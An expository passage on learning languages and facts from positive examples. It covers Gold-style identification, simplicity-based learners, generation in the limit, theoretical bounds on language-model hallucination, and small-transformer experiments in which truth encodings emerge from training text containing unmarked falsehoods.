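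This works only for a learner that already knows the rule. If a country may have two capitals, learning that Paris is a capital of France is no evidence that Rome isn't. Suppose the learner considers it possible that only the first n places on an endless list have a second capital, for any n, or that all of them do. It then faces the same problem as in the lighthouse example, with "Place n has a second capital" in place of "The lamp burned on night n".

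Many real rules of this kind also have exceptions. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, discuss the English past tense. A verb usually has one past tense, so a child who keeps hearing "went" has some reason to reject "goed". But American English has both "dived" and "dove". Chater and Vitányi follow the psychologists Rohde and Plaut, who argued that many theories of how children learn without correction rely on such "soft" rules and on the child never hearing the alternative form. The more often a child hears "went", the less plausible it becomes that "goed" is also correct but has never come up.

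Gold's framework doesn't allow this inference. His learner must also succeed on a text in which "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion uses of "went". To treat absence as evidence, the learner needs some assurance that correct forms won't take that long to appear.

### Random examples from an unknown distribution

One way to exclude misleading texts is to assume that the examples are independent random draws from a distribution that gives every true statement a positive probability and every false statement none. This doesn't help the learner if any such distribution is allowed. A collection that no learner can identify from texts stays unidentifiable from random draws, even if the distribution is computable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* attributes this result to a 1988 paper by Angluin. Accepting a lower probability of success doesn't help either. Kapur and Bilardi's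 *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input* shows that the families a learner can identify with a probability above 1/2, whatever the distribution, are exactly those it can identify from every text.

In the lighthouse example, an adversary who can't choose the order of the examples can still choose their probabilities. Suppose a learner guesses "one night" after 1,000 reports that all concern night 1. The adversary lets the lamp burn every night, but gives all the nights after the first a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. There is then a 99% chance that the first 1,000 reports all concern night 1 and the learner guesses wrong. Next, the adversary makes all the nights after the second so rare that the learner will probably guess "two nights" before any of them comes up, and continues in the same way. The first stage has a 1% chance of failing. If the adversary halves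 this chance at each later stage, the total stays below 2%, so with a probability above 98% the learner never settles on the truth that the lamp always burns.

### What changes when the learner knows the distributions

The adversary's plan depends on making some true statements arbitrarily rare. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, let the learner calculate a minimum probability for each string in each candidate language. The learner can then identify the correct language with probability one in any family for which a program can list the languages and decide which strings belong to each. For instance, suppose the learner knows that if the lamp burned on night 4, at least 1 report in 1,000 concerns that night. If the lamp did burn then, the probability that none of 10,000 reports mentions that night is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

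Angluin's 1988 paper also contains a positive result, which Vitányi and Chater (2013) describe in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*. The learner has a list of candidate distributions and a program that approximates the probabilities in each one. A wrong distribution gives at least one string the wrong probability, and with enough data the observed frequency of that string shows the error. Once the learner has the right distribution, the strings with positive probability make up the language.

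No such list can include every computable distribution, because a program could go through the list and construct a distribution that differs from every entry. This is why Angluin's two results are consistent. Even if some program could calculate the true distribution, the learner still needs a list that includes it.

Clark and Thollard, in *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples*, argue that some link between a language and its distribution is natural, since the people who produce the sentences have learned the language. They study regular languages and assume that a finite automaton with probabilities on its transitions produces the examples. The number of examples their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton and a few other quantities. With high probability, it finds a language that lies inside the target and misses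 only a small share of the examples. They had to require that the language lie inside the target because a hypothesis that accepts every string makes no errors when it is tested only on random true sentences.

### Why smaller hypotheses gain from random examples

Random examples can favor a narrow hypothesis very quickly. Suppose that the lamp burned either on the first 10 nights or on the first 100, and that each report picks one of the burning nights at random. Five reports mention nights 3, 8, 2, 9 and 5. Each of these had a probability of 1/10 in the first world and 1/100 in the second, so the likelihood ratio is

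(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/100)⁵ = 100,000.

This effect is called the *size principle*. Even a learner that initially considered the larger world 1,000 times as likely would now favor the smaller one by 100 to 1. The learner has seen no negative statements about nights 11 to 100. A single report of night 40 would make it favor the larger world, because the smaller one doesn't allow that report.

But the ratio depends on how the reports arise. If they all come from a keeper who worked only the first ten nights, each report has a probability of 1/10 in both worlds, so the five reports carry no information about the later nights.

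In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) applied this kind of reasoning to grammars. His learner gives each grammar a starting probability, usually higher for simpler grammars, and multiplies it by the probability that the grammar would produce the sample. It then selects the grammar with the highest product.

In one of Horning's examples, the sample consists of ten strings of a's and b's, such as "abba" and "bbaba", with 32 letters in total. One grammar permits every string of these letters. Another permits only strings with an even number of a's, which all ten strings have. At each letter, the first grammar allows four options and the second allows three, so the sample is (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as probable under the second. The second grammar is more complicated, so it starts out only 1/256 as probable as the first, but after the sample it is about 39 times as probable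 (he rounded and got 44). The learner therefore rejects "ab", which has an odd number of a's, without having seen it marked as wrong.

Horning proved that the chance of naming any grammar but the best one eventually falls below any chosen level. Nonzero starting probabilities can delay this but not prevent it. Angluin's negative result doesn't apply to his learner because each of his grammars comes with fixed probabilities for its strings, which gives the learner a list of candidate distributions. He called the independence of the examples "the really strong condition". He thought it was almost certainly valid for photographs of particle tracks and perhaps a good approximation for speech, but wrong for some other uses.

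### Learning by simplicity

Chater and Vitányi assume much less about the source of the text, only that it is some computer program supplied with random coin flips. Their learner gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin n times, so shorter programs get more weight. It predicts the next symbol by combining the predictions of all the programs that fit the text so far.

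Let μ be the true distribution of texts, λ the learner's distribution and k the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. That program is among those that the learner considers, with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. So for every text x,

λ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ μ(x).

A learner that compresses the text with its own predictions uses, on average, at most k more bits than one that knows μ, no matter how long the text is. Ray Solomonoff used this in 1978 to derive a bound on prediction errors. The squared differences between the learner's probability and the true one at each symbol have an expected total of at most (ln 2 / 2)k, or about 0.35k, over an endless text. For a source that a 1,000-bit program can generate, the total is at most 347, so the average squared error per symbol approaches zero.

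Chater and Vitányi's *overgeneralization theorem* uses the same budget of k bits. Suppose the learner gives a total probability of Δ to words that the grammar forbids at some point in the text. Even if it divides the rest perfectly, each permitted word gets only 1 − Δ of its true probability, which wastes at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) bits. Since the total waste can't exceed k bits on average, the expected sum of Δ over the whole text is at most 0.69k. A second theorem limits how often the learner gives permitted words far too little probability. With k = 1,000, the learner will on average give the next word less than a hundredth of its true probability at most about 190 times.

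Chater and Vitányi conclude that their learner can eventually judge grammaticality very accurately from positive examples alone. This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because Gold's learner must identify the exact language on every possible text, while theirs only has to predict well on texts that a computable process generates. They note that a disagreement over a sentence of ten billion words would hardly count against their learner.

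They also note that no computer can calculate λ exactly, and that the theorems don't give the amount of text a learner needs to judge a particular construction. The grammaticality result also assumes text without errors. The overgeneralization theorem covers only what nobody writes, so if people sometimes write that Rome is the capital of France, it doesn't limit the probability of that error.

The bounds also weight each context by how often it occurs. A learner could be entirely wrong about a village that the text mentions once in a billion words, and its average error would barely increase. That weighting is reasonable for predicting text, but a user who asks about the village needs a correct answer.

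### The negative signal in next-token training

Training on next-token loss has a similar effect, through simpler arithmetic. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Every positive example includes an implicit negative signal in the slope of the loss. When "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", the slope is p − 1 for the score of "Paris" and p for the score of every other token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A training step therefore raises the score of "Paris" and lowers every other score in proportion to its token's probability. If "Rome" was the most probable of the other tokens, its score falls the most.

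The table shows one step for a model with three possible answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the step changes the scores directly by the size of the slope. In practice, training changes the weights that produce the scores, usually in much smaller steps.

| Token | Undecided model, before | After | Mistaken model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Rome | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
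| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In both cases the total probability of the wrong answers falls. But in the mistaken model the probability of "Lyon" rises, because "Rome" loses so much that both "Paris" and "Lyon" gain. The signal lowers the probability of whatever the model expected instead of "Paris", whether or not it was false. A label that marked "Lyon" as wrong would lower the probability of that answer specifically.

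Overgeneralizing increases a language model's loss in the same way as in Chater and Vitányi's proof. If the model gives 30% of its probability to words that never follow "The capital of France is", its average loss there is at least −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, above the minimum. Training tends to reduce this excess. However, Solomonoff's bound doesn't apply to a neural network, because it is for a learner that considers every program, and a neural network doesn't.

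### Rare truths look like falsehoods

All of these methods treat a statement's absence from text as evidence that it is false, but a true statement may be absent because it is too obscure for anyone to have written down, or too obvious, like the fact that Paris is larger than a teapot.

The more often a statement would have appeared if it were true, the more strongly its absence suggests that it is false. The following figures assume that mentions occur independently and that false statements never appear.

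| Expected mentions if true | Chance of no mention if true | Odds that absence gives against the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

The statement that Rome is the capital of France belongs far above the first row, because a text that mentions France thousands of times would surely have named its capital. The birthplace of a village mayor may belong in the last row. In that row, neither the true answer nor any of the false ones is ever mentioned, so the learner has almost no reason to prefer one over another.

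A low probability is therefore not a judgment that something is false. Clark and Thollard point out that a learner trying to match a distribution as closely as possible, by the same measure of waste that Chater and Vitányi use, must give every string a positive probability. They call the resulting hypotheses "useless" for deciding which strings belong to the language. A cut-off would classify each string, but any cut-off low enough to admit the rarest truths may also admit many falsehoods.

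Exclusivity can help to separate false statements from true but unlikely ones. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.0001 after "The capital of France is", and gives "Gap" the same probability after "One of the towns in France is". Rome is the wrong answer, but Gap is a real town in the French Alps. The same probability means different things here because the first prompt has one correct answer and the second has thousands.

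A learner can get some evidence from text about whether a country has only one capital. If France had two capitals and writers named them equally often, the probability that twenty sentences in a row would all name Paris would be about one in a million. But if a text almost always named Pretoria as the capital of South Africa, the same learner would wrongly reject Bloemfontein, which is also a capital.

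## Proofs about speaking truly without recognizing falsehood

A learner that can't tell whether Bloemfontein is a capital of South Africa can still say true things about the country's capitals by mentioning only Pretoria. It can't avoid Bloemfontein this way when it has to judge statements that others choose.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan made this difference precise in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Their learner receives the same kind of text as Gold's, but after each example it outputs a statement instead of naming a language. It *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, every output is a member of K that has not yet appeared in the text. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are true. All candidate languages must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new statements.

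They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection. This includes all the collections for which identification, and therefore detection, is impossible.

### Retreating to a smaller world

In some collections, a few examples guarantee further truths. Suppose K is one of the evenly spaced sequences of integers from the earlier example, and the text includes 4 and 7. The gap between neighbouring members must divide 3, so 10, 13 and 16 are also in K. The learner can keep generating members this way forever without finding out whether the sequence has a lowest member.

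Other collections offer no such guarantee. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider sequences that can have any finite set of stray numbers mixed in. However many examples the learner has seen, they could all be strays, so no further number is certain to be in K. The learner has to risk mistakes, but in such a way that it eventually stops making them.

A learner that speaks from the first candidate on the list that fits the text can go on making false statements forever. Suppose a lamp has burned every night since it was first lit. In World 1 it was first lit on night 1, in World 2 on night 2, and so on, so each world is smaller than the one before. If World 3 is the true one, every report also fits World 1, so the learner never gives up World 1 and can keep stating falsely that the lamp burned on night 1.

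Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner moves towards smaller worlds instead. At step t, it considers the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain every example shown so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. The learner takes the last critical candidate and outputs its first statement that the text hasn't shown. The table shows its steps when World 3 is true.

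| Step | The text reports | The learner speaks from | Its output | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night 9 | World 1 | Night 1 | No |
| 2 | Night 8 | World 2 | Night 2 | No |
| 3 | Night 7 | World 3 | Night 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Night 5 | World 4 | Night 4 | Yes |
| 5 | Night 6 | World 5 | Night 10 | Yes |
| 6 | Night 3 | World 3 | Night 4 | Yes |

At steps 4 and 5 the learner has the wrong world, but its outputs are true because Worlds 4 and 5 lie inside World 3.

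The general proof relies on the same fact. Every candidate ahead of K on the list either contains all of K or lacks some member of it. Those that lack a member drop out once that member appears in the text. Once all of these have dropped out, K lies inside every remaining candidate ahead of it, so K is critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside K. So once t is large enough to include K, the learner speaks from K or a part of it.

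There may be no program that can decide whether one infinite set lies inside another. The final version of the algorithm avoids this problem by comparing only finite portions of the candidates, which it extends as it runs. It only needs to check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate.

### A truthful speaker that can't judge others

In the earlier example, the lighthouse lamp may go out for good after any number of nights, or never. If we add a harbour lamp that burns every night in all of these worlds, and the text reports both lamps, then a learner that talks only about the harbour lamp is truthful from its first statement, even if it cannot judge statements about the lighthouse lamp.

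Suppose another speaker asserts, for every night, that the lighthouse lamp burned. The world in which all of these assertions are true still has no tell-tale, so by the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues, no detector can handle this collection. The learner's record of making only true statements doesn't help, because the learner never had to say anything about the lighthouse.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes its last mistake at some finite step, but in general it can't determine that this step has passed.

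### What the speaker leaves out

The harbour-lamp speaker avoids error by ignoring half of its subject. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied in *On the Limits of Language Generation* whether a learner can avoid this cost. They train a generator on a set Sₙ of n independent random draws from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the members of K. Write supp(Gₙ) for the set of strings that the trained generator can output. For every K in the collection and every such distribution, they require the following as n grows:

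- *consistency*: the probability that supp(Gₙ) ⊆ K ∖ Sₙ approaches 1;
- *breadth*: the probability that supp(Gₙ) ⊇ K ∖ Sₙ approaches 1.

A generator with both properties can eventually output every unseen truth and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that such a generator is impossible for every collection that a learner can't identify from a text. Their proof assumes that a program can work out whether the generator could ever output a given string. They show that this assumption holds for any generator that builds its output token by token, as language models do.

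Such a generator would supply the missing negative examples. If it can output exactly the unseen members of K, then any string that it can't output and that hasn't appeared in the text must be false. A learner could query the generator about one string after another and get a correct label for each. Gold's learner could then identify K from these labels, which contradicts the assumption that K can't be identified.

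*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) removed the assumption about programs for one specially built collection. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) is one of two works that extended the result to all collections that violate a version of Angluin's condition.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that two weaker forms of breadth are impossible for the same collections as breadth itself if the set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. *Approximate breadth* requires supp(Gₙ) to lie inside K and miss only finitely many of its members. The harbour-lamp speaker achieves this if the lighthouse lamp ever goes out, but not if it burns forever. *Unambiguous generation* allows false outputs if supp(Gₙ) differs from K in fewer strings than from any other candidate.

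According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Kleinberg and Wei showed in 2025 that, for every countable collection, a learner can eventually stop making errors and still output at least an eighth of K, counting everything it outputs over an endless run. For some collections, however, no learner can ensure that the outputs possible at each late step cover a fixed share of K.

Negative examples remove the conflict. With a complete presentation, Gold's learner can identify K in any countable collection of languages and then generate all of K. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. But the proof, like the one for detection, assumes labels that eventually cover every string.

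A learner that can separate truths from falsehoods may still not know which group is true. Li and colleagues point out that a world and its exact opposite fit the same unlabelled pairs of one truth and one falsehood. If a lamp burned either on all even nights or on all odd nights, the pair "night 3, night 4" fits both worlds, and so does every other correct pair. A learner could sort all the nights perfectly into two groups and then output only falsehoods. One positive example is enough to identify the true group.

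### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues study a speaker that can't choose its subjects so freely. A base model, which has had only pretraining, has to match the distribution of its training text. If a tenth of the text gives people's birthdays, about a tenth of the model's output should too.

They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Let p be the distribution of the text and q that of the model. They then define a classification problem called *Is-It-Valid*. Half of its items are random draws from the training distribution, with the label "valid", and half are random draws from E, with the label "error". Any base model can serve as a classifier for this problem by accepting a string x if q(x) > 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The bound is

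err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that the model generates an error, q(E) |
| err_iiv | The share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misclassifies |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | The number of valid strings divided by the number of errors |
| δ | \|q(A) − p(A)\|, where A is the set of strings that the model accepts |

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model gives it a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects truths, some share of the training text lies below the cut-off, and the share of the model's output below the cut-off must be the same to within δ. Valid strings below the cut-off can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.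 The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors.

Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose the text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model, when asked, gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since the classifier accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

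Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, each time requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Why error-free text doesn't help

This result doesn't depend on false statements in the training text. The model produces wrong dates because it also generates birthdays for people whose birthdays weren't in that text. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the text contains errors.

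A model that only recites its training text would never err, and the bound allows for this through δ. Such a model puts all of its probability on strings it has seen. If the sample left out facts that make up a fifth of the distribution, p gives the seen strings only four fifths. So δ is 0.2, which cancels the errors that the bound would otherwise require.

Pretraining tends not to produce such a model. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted strings by a factor s and rescaling the rest to match. They show that δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to s, at s = 1. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training will tend to make that change if it can. They call δ a measure of *miscalibration*, because it compares how much probability the model puts above a cut-off with how much the training distribution puts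 there. It is a weak measure, since a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues find generation harder than classification, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan find it easier than identification, because the two results place different requirements on the generator. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may restrict its output to any part of K, however small. Kalai and colleagues' calibrated base model has to produce statements about unfamiliar birthdays as often as people do, and it can't do that without error unless it can distinguish true dates from false ones.

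### Facts that appear once

Nobody can list the birthdays that are missing from a text, but it's possible to estimate how often they would come up. Alan Turing devised a method for this kind of problem: the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues use it for facts that follow no pattern, with each correct answer drawn at random and independently of the others. Let N be the number of training examples, and let the *singleton rate* sr be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

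err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

If 20% of the birthday statements in a text are singletons, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But the correction terms in their formula can be large. For a calibrated model and a million training statements, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at least 7.7%. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum is 18%.

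A model could memorize every birthday that appears once and make errors only when it guesses about people it has never read about. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model of this kind can have an error rate close to sr, so the bound can't be much higher.

Labelled falsehoods would add little here. If a label rules out August 29 as someone's birthday, 364 dates remain, and 363 of them are also wrong. Negative examples are valuable when knowing one falsehood helps a model identify others, but arbitrary facts aren't connected in this way.

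More data doesn't remove errors that come from a model's design. Older *trigram* models predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind" and the two openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

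### When the text contains falsehoods

The results so far assume that the text contains only truths. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* relaxes this assumption and defines the *noise rate* Rₙ as the share of the first n examples that lie outside K. Nothing marks these examples as false.

| Noise | Exact condition | Collections that allow generation in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Only finitely many examples lie outside K | All countable ones |
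| Vanishing | Rₙ approaches 0 as n grows | All countable ones |
| Constant, at rate c | Rₙ ≤ c for all sufficiently large n | Only some |

A learner can handle finitely many false statements in the text just by lengthening its list of candidates. For each candidate world, it adds every version with finitely many extra statements, and then it runs Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. The text is a clean text for one of these candidates, the true world K plus the false statements. Eventually the learner outputs only members of that enlarged world that have not yet appeared in the text. Once all the false statements have appeared, every such output is true.

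The learner never finds out which examples were false. It avoids repeating them only because the rules require new statements. A deployed model has no such rule, and users will ask it about errors it has read.

Vanishing noise can still include infinitely many falsehoods, so a finite list of them is not enough. The learner instead gives each candidate a tolerance: 1/4 for the first, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third, and so on. It moves a candidate down the ranking whenever that candidate's noise rate exceeds its tolerance. Then it takes as many of the top-ranked candidates as it can while they still have infinitely many statements in common, and outputs a statement they all share.

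The true world K, and every world that remains ranked above it, eventually stays within its tolerance and stops falling in the ranking. The tolerances add up to 1/2, so at least half of the examples belong to all of these worlds. The worlds therefore share infinitely many statements, and because the learner includes K among them, its output is true. This works even if the text omits many truths, as long as infinitely many appear.

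At a constant noise rate c, generation is possible exactly when no sequence of examples can stay within that rate in each of finitely many worlds that have only finitely many statements in common. The result again allows for omissions. Suppose there are ten possible worlds, and in each the lamp is dark on every night whose number ends in a particular digit. The text reports that the lamp burned every night. In each world, about 10% of these reports are false. If the noise rate may be as high as 11%, any of the ten worlds could be the true one. Every report the learner could output is false in one of them, so the learner errs infinitely often in at least one world.

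One negative example would solve the problem, because labeling "The lamp burned on night 13" as false leaves only the world in which the lamp is dark on nights ending in 3. With more worlds, the same construction makes the learner fail at any constant noise rate above zero, such as 1%.

Falsehoods in the text also reduce how much of K a learner can be guaranteed to output. With finitely many falsehoods, it can still output an eighth of K in the long run. With infinitely many, however rare, some countable collections allow no guarantee of covering any positive share. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* restores such a guarantee when the fraction of falsehoods approaches zero, provided the text presents simple truths before hard ones. This resembles curriculum learning, in which developers order training data from easy to difficult.

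A few falsehoods can matter more if the learner has a deadline. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, consider *uniform* generation, in which the learner must be right after a fixed number of examples, whatever the target and the order of the text. They prove that a single unmarked falsehood makes this impossible for some collections that allow it with clean text. But if a learner can handle one falsehood, then for any fixed larger number some learner can handle that many, though it may need a later deadline.

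### Abstaining, and how often errors occur

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it isn't calibrated, so δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Their result applies to base models, and post-training can move a model away from calibration. In OpenAI's published data, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Whether post-training makes models abstain depends largely on whether its scoring rewards them for it.

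In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) raises similar objections to a 2024 proof by a different Xu and two colleagues that any model makes infinitely many errors in some possible world. Xu (2025) argues that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so a training set could in principle cover them all, and that the proof counts "I don't know" as an error whenever it differs from the one correct answer.

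A speaker can also make infinitely many errors but make them very rarely. One that errs at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only seven errors in its first million statements. Xu cites work by Suzuki and colleagues, who prove that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. This objection applies to the theorems about errors in the limit, including the impossibility of breadth. It is weaker against the singleton bound, which does give a frequency of errors, though only for calibrated models and facts without a pattern.

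Xu nevertheless considers some hallucination inevitable, because future questions may not resemble the training data. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining on everything unfamiliar, but it would lose many correct answers. For example, a model trained on "1+1=2" and "x*2=x+x" should be able to answer "what is 1*2", even if that question was not in its training data. Xu's argument shows that such generalization can fail, but not how often it does. He also applies the argument to a second model trained to catch the first one's errors, since that model too must judge statements unlike any in its training data.

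## Training experiments with a small share of unmarked falsehoods

In the proofs so far, unmarked falsehoods only hinder the learner, but they can also be useful to a language model. A page that names Rome as the capital of France may well get other capitals wrong, so a model that detects the error can predict the rest of the page better. This assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which Ravfogel and colleagues call the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. They generated artificial text in which the assumption holds exactly and trained small transformers on it.

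### A hidden bit worth inferring

Each four-token training sequence contains a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. The program that generates the text draws a hidden *truth bit* for each sequence, which is 1 with probability ρ. If the bit is 1, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program picks both attributes at random, which might give "France Lima Japan Oslo". The false sequences have no label, but a model that has learned the capital of France can infer the bit from the first two tokens.

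If ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 possible attributes, a model that ignores the first pair does best by giving "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.99 whenever the third token is "Japan". Its loss on the last token is then 0.01 in a true sequence and, on average, about 10.8 in a false one. A model that infers the bit can give "Tokyo" a probability near 1 after a correct pair, and 1/512 to every attribute after a wrong one. Its loss is then about 0 in a true sequence and 6.2 in a false one. This is lower by 0.01 on 99% of the sequences and by 4.6 on the other 1%, an average reduction of 0.056.

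When there are many possible attributes, the average saving approaches the *binary entropy* of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Average saving on the last token | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.99, over 80% of the saving comes from the few false sequences, on which the other model is confidently wrong. If every sequence is true, inferring the bit saves nothing.

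### How the model compares two facts

To see how a transformer could infer the bit, Ravfogel and colleagues simplified it further. Their simplified model has one layer, and its attention gives equal weight to every token read so far. Each token has its own coordinate in the model's internal vector. Training adjusts only one matrix, which determines what each token contributes to that vector. When they trained this model on 20 subjects with ρ = 0.8, the matrix developed a clear pattern:

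1. "France" adds its stored attribute, Paris, and subtracts France.
2. An attribute does the reverse. "Paris" adds its subject, France, and subtracts Paris.
3. Attention averages the contributions. For "France Paris" they cancel, since −France + Paris + France − Paris = 0. For "France Rome" they leave −France + Paris + Italy − Rome.
4. A normalization step divides the whole vector by its length.

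Without step 4, no linear classifier could separate the true pairs from the false ones. The sum of the vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contains the same contributions as the sum for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". A linear classifier therefore gives the two true pairs the same total score as the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above its cut-off and both false pairs below it.

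Normalization makes the difference linear because a mismatch leaves a longer vector. Besides the contributions above, the vector contains a component of size 1 for the current token and another for its position. If all the weights in the pattern equal 1, the vector's length is √2 after a matching pair and √3 after a mismatch. Dividing by the length makes the position component 0.71 for a match and 0.58 for a mismatch. A single cut-off between these values separates matches from mismatches for every country.

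The same step makes the model more confident after a true pair. In "France Paris Japan", the first pair cancels, and normalization amplifies what remains, including "Tokyo". In "France Rome Japan", the recalled "Paris" doesn't cancel and ties with "Tokyo" for the highest score. Ideally, the model would give all attributes the same probability here. The mechanism only approximates this, but it does make the model less sure of "Tokyo".

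### Memorization first, truth encoding later

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters, including the attention weights and token vectors. The text had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, ρ was 0.99, and each batch had 128 sequences.

Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the facts. It gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 in both true and false sequences, so the first pair did not yet affect its prediction. The truth encoding emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had trained on about a million sequences, roughly 10,000 of them false. A linear probe, trained with labels that the model never received, could then classify the first pair as true or false from the model's activations. At about the same time, the model began to assign "Tokyo" a lower probability after a false first pair.

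Memorization may have come first because a model has to store the capital of France before it can check "France Lima" against it. The truth bit also reduces the loss much less than learning the facts does.

The route varied with the model's depth. In four of five runs with three layers, the model made the comparison at the first attribute and then copied the result to the second subject, where it was needed.

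### One false sequence in a thousand, or none

The encoding took longer to appear as ρ rose, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 1, with only true sequences, the fully trained model never developed it, but the simplified model with fixed attention did.

Unlike the other model, the one trained only on true sequences can ignore the first pair. If every sequence is true, "France Paris" doesn't help predict what follows "Japan", and the recalled "Paris" competes with "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues calculated that training on true sequences would first shift attention towards the most recent token, "Japan". Once the model attends only to "Japan", its vector at that position no longer contains any information about the first pair, including whether the pair was correct.

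Attention is fixed in the simplified model, so the model has to combine both members of the first pair whether or not this helps. The cancelling pattern develops as a by-product of learning to recall facts through a normalization step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a few training steps can produce this pattern at ρ = 1.

Their attention calculation doesn't explain why the fully trained model keeps attending to the first pair when ρ is below 1. The entropy formula suggests that it does so because any false sequences make the first pair useful. At ρ = 0.999, a full run of 50,000 batches contains about 6,400 false sequences, and an average reduction in loss of less than 0.01 was evidently enough to maintain this attention. In these experiments, true statements could produce the comparison, but the fully trained model developed it only when some unmarked falsehoods made it useful.

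The artificial text makes the task easier in two ways. Each subject has exactly one attribute, so "Paris" rules out every other capital of France. The errors are also random, so any particular one is very rare. At ρ = 0.99, a given wrong capital, such as "Lima", follows in about one in 51,000 sequences that begin with "France". Since "true" here means "usual", a common enough misconception would count as true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also raises the possibility that errors consistent with one another may be harder to reject than random ones.

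### Natural sentences and larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues next used sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple statements of fact, such as where a person worked or which language they spoke. They made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type, then joined the sentences into pairs, either both true or both false. They trained small, otherwise standard transformers on these pairs, with ρ = 0.99. Again the models memorized the facts first, then developed a linear truth encoding and became less certain in false sequences. By the end, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether an encoding learned from statements about workplaces would also separate true from false statements about languages.

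They also tested Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text. When a sentence about the language a person speaks followed two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A probability of 50% would fall to 11%. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but the model could also have continued the pattern of wrong answers in the prompt without having learned that errors cluster on the web.

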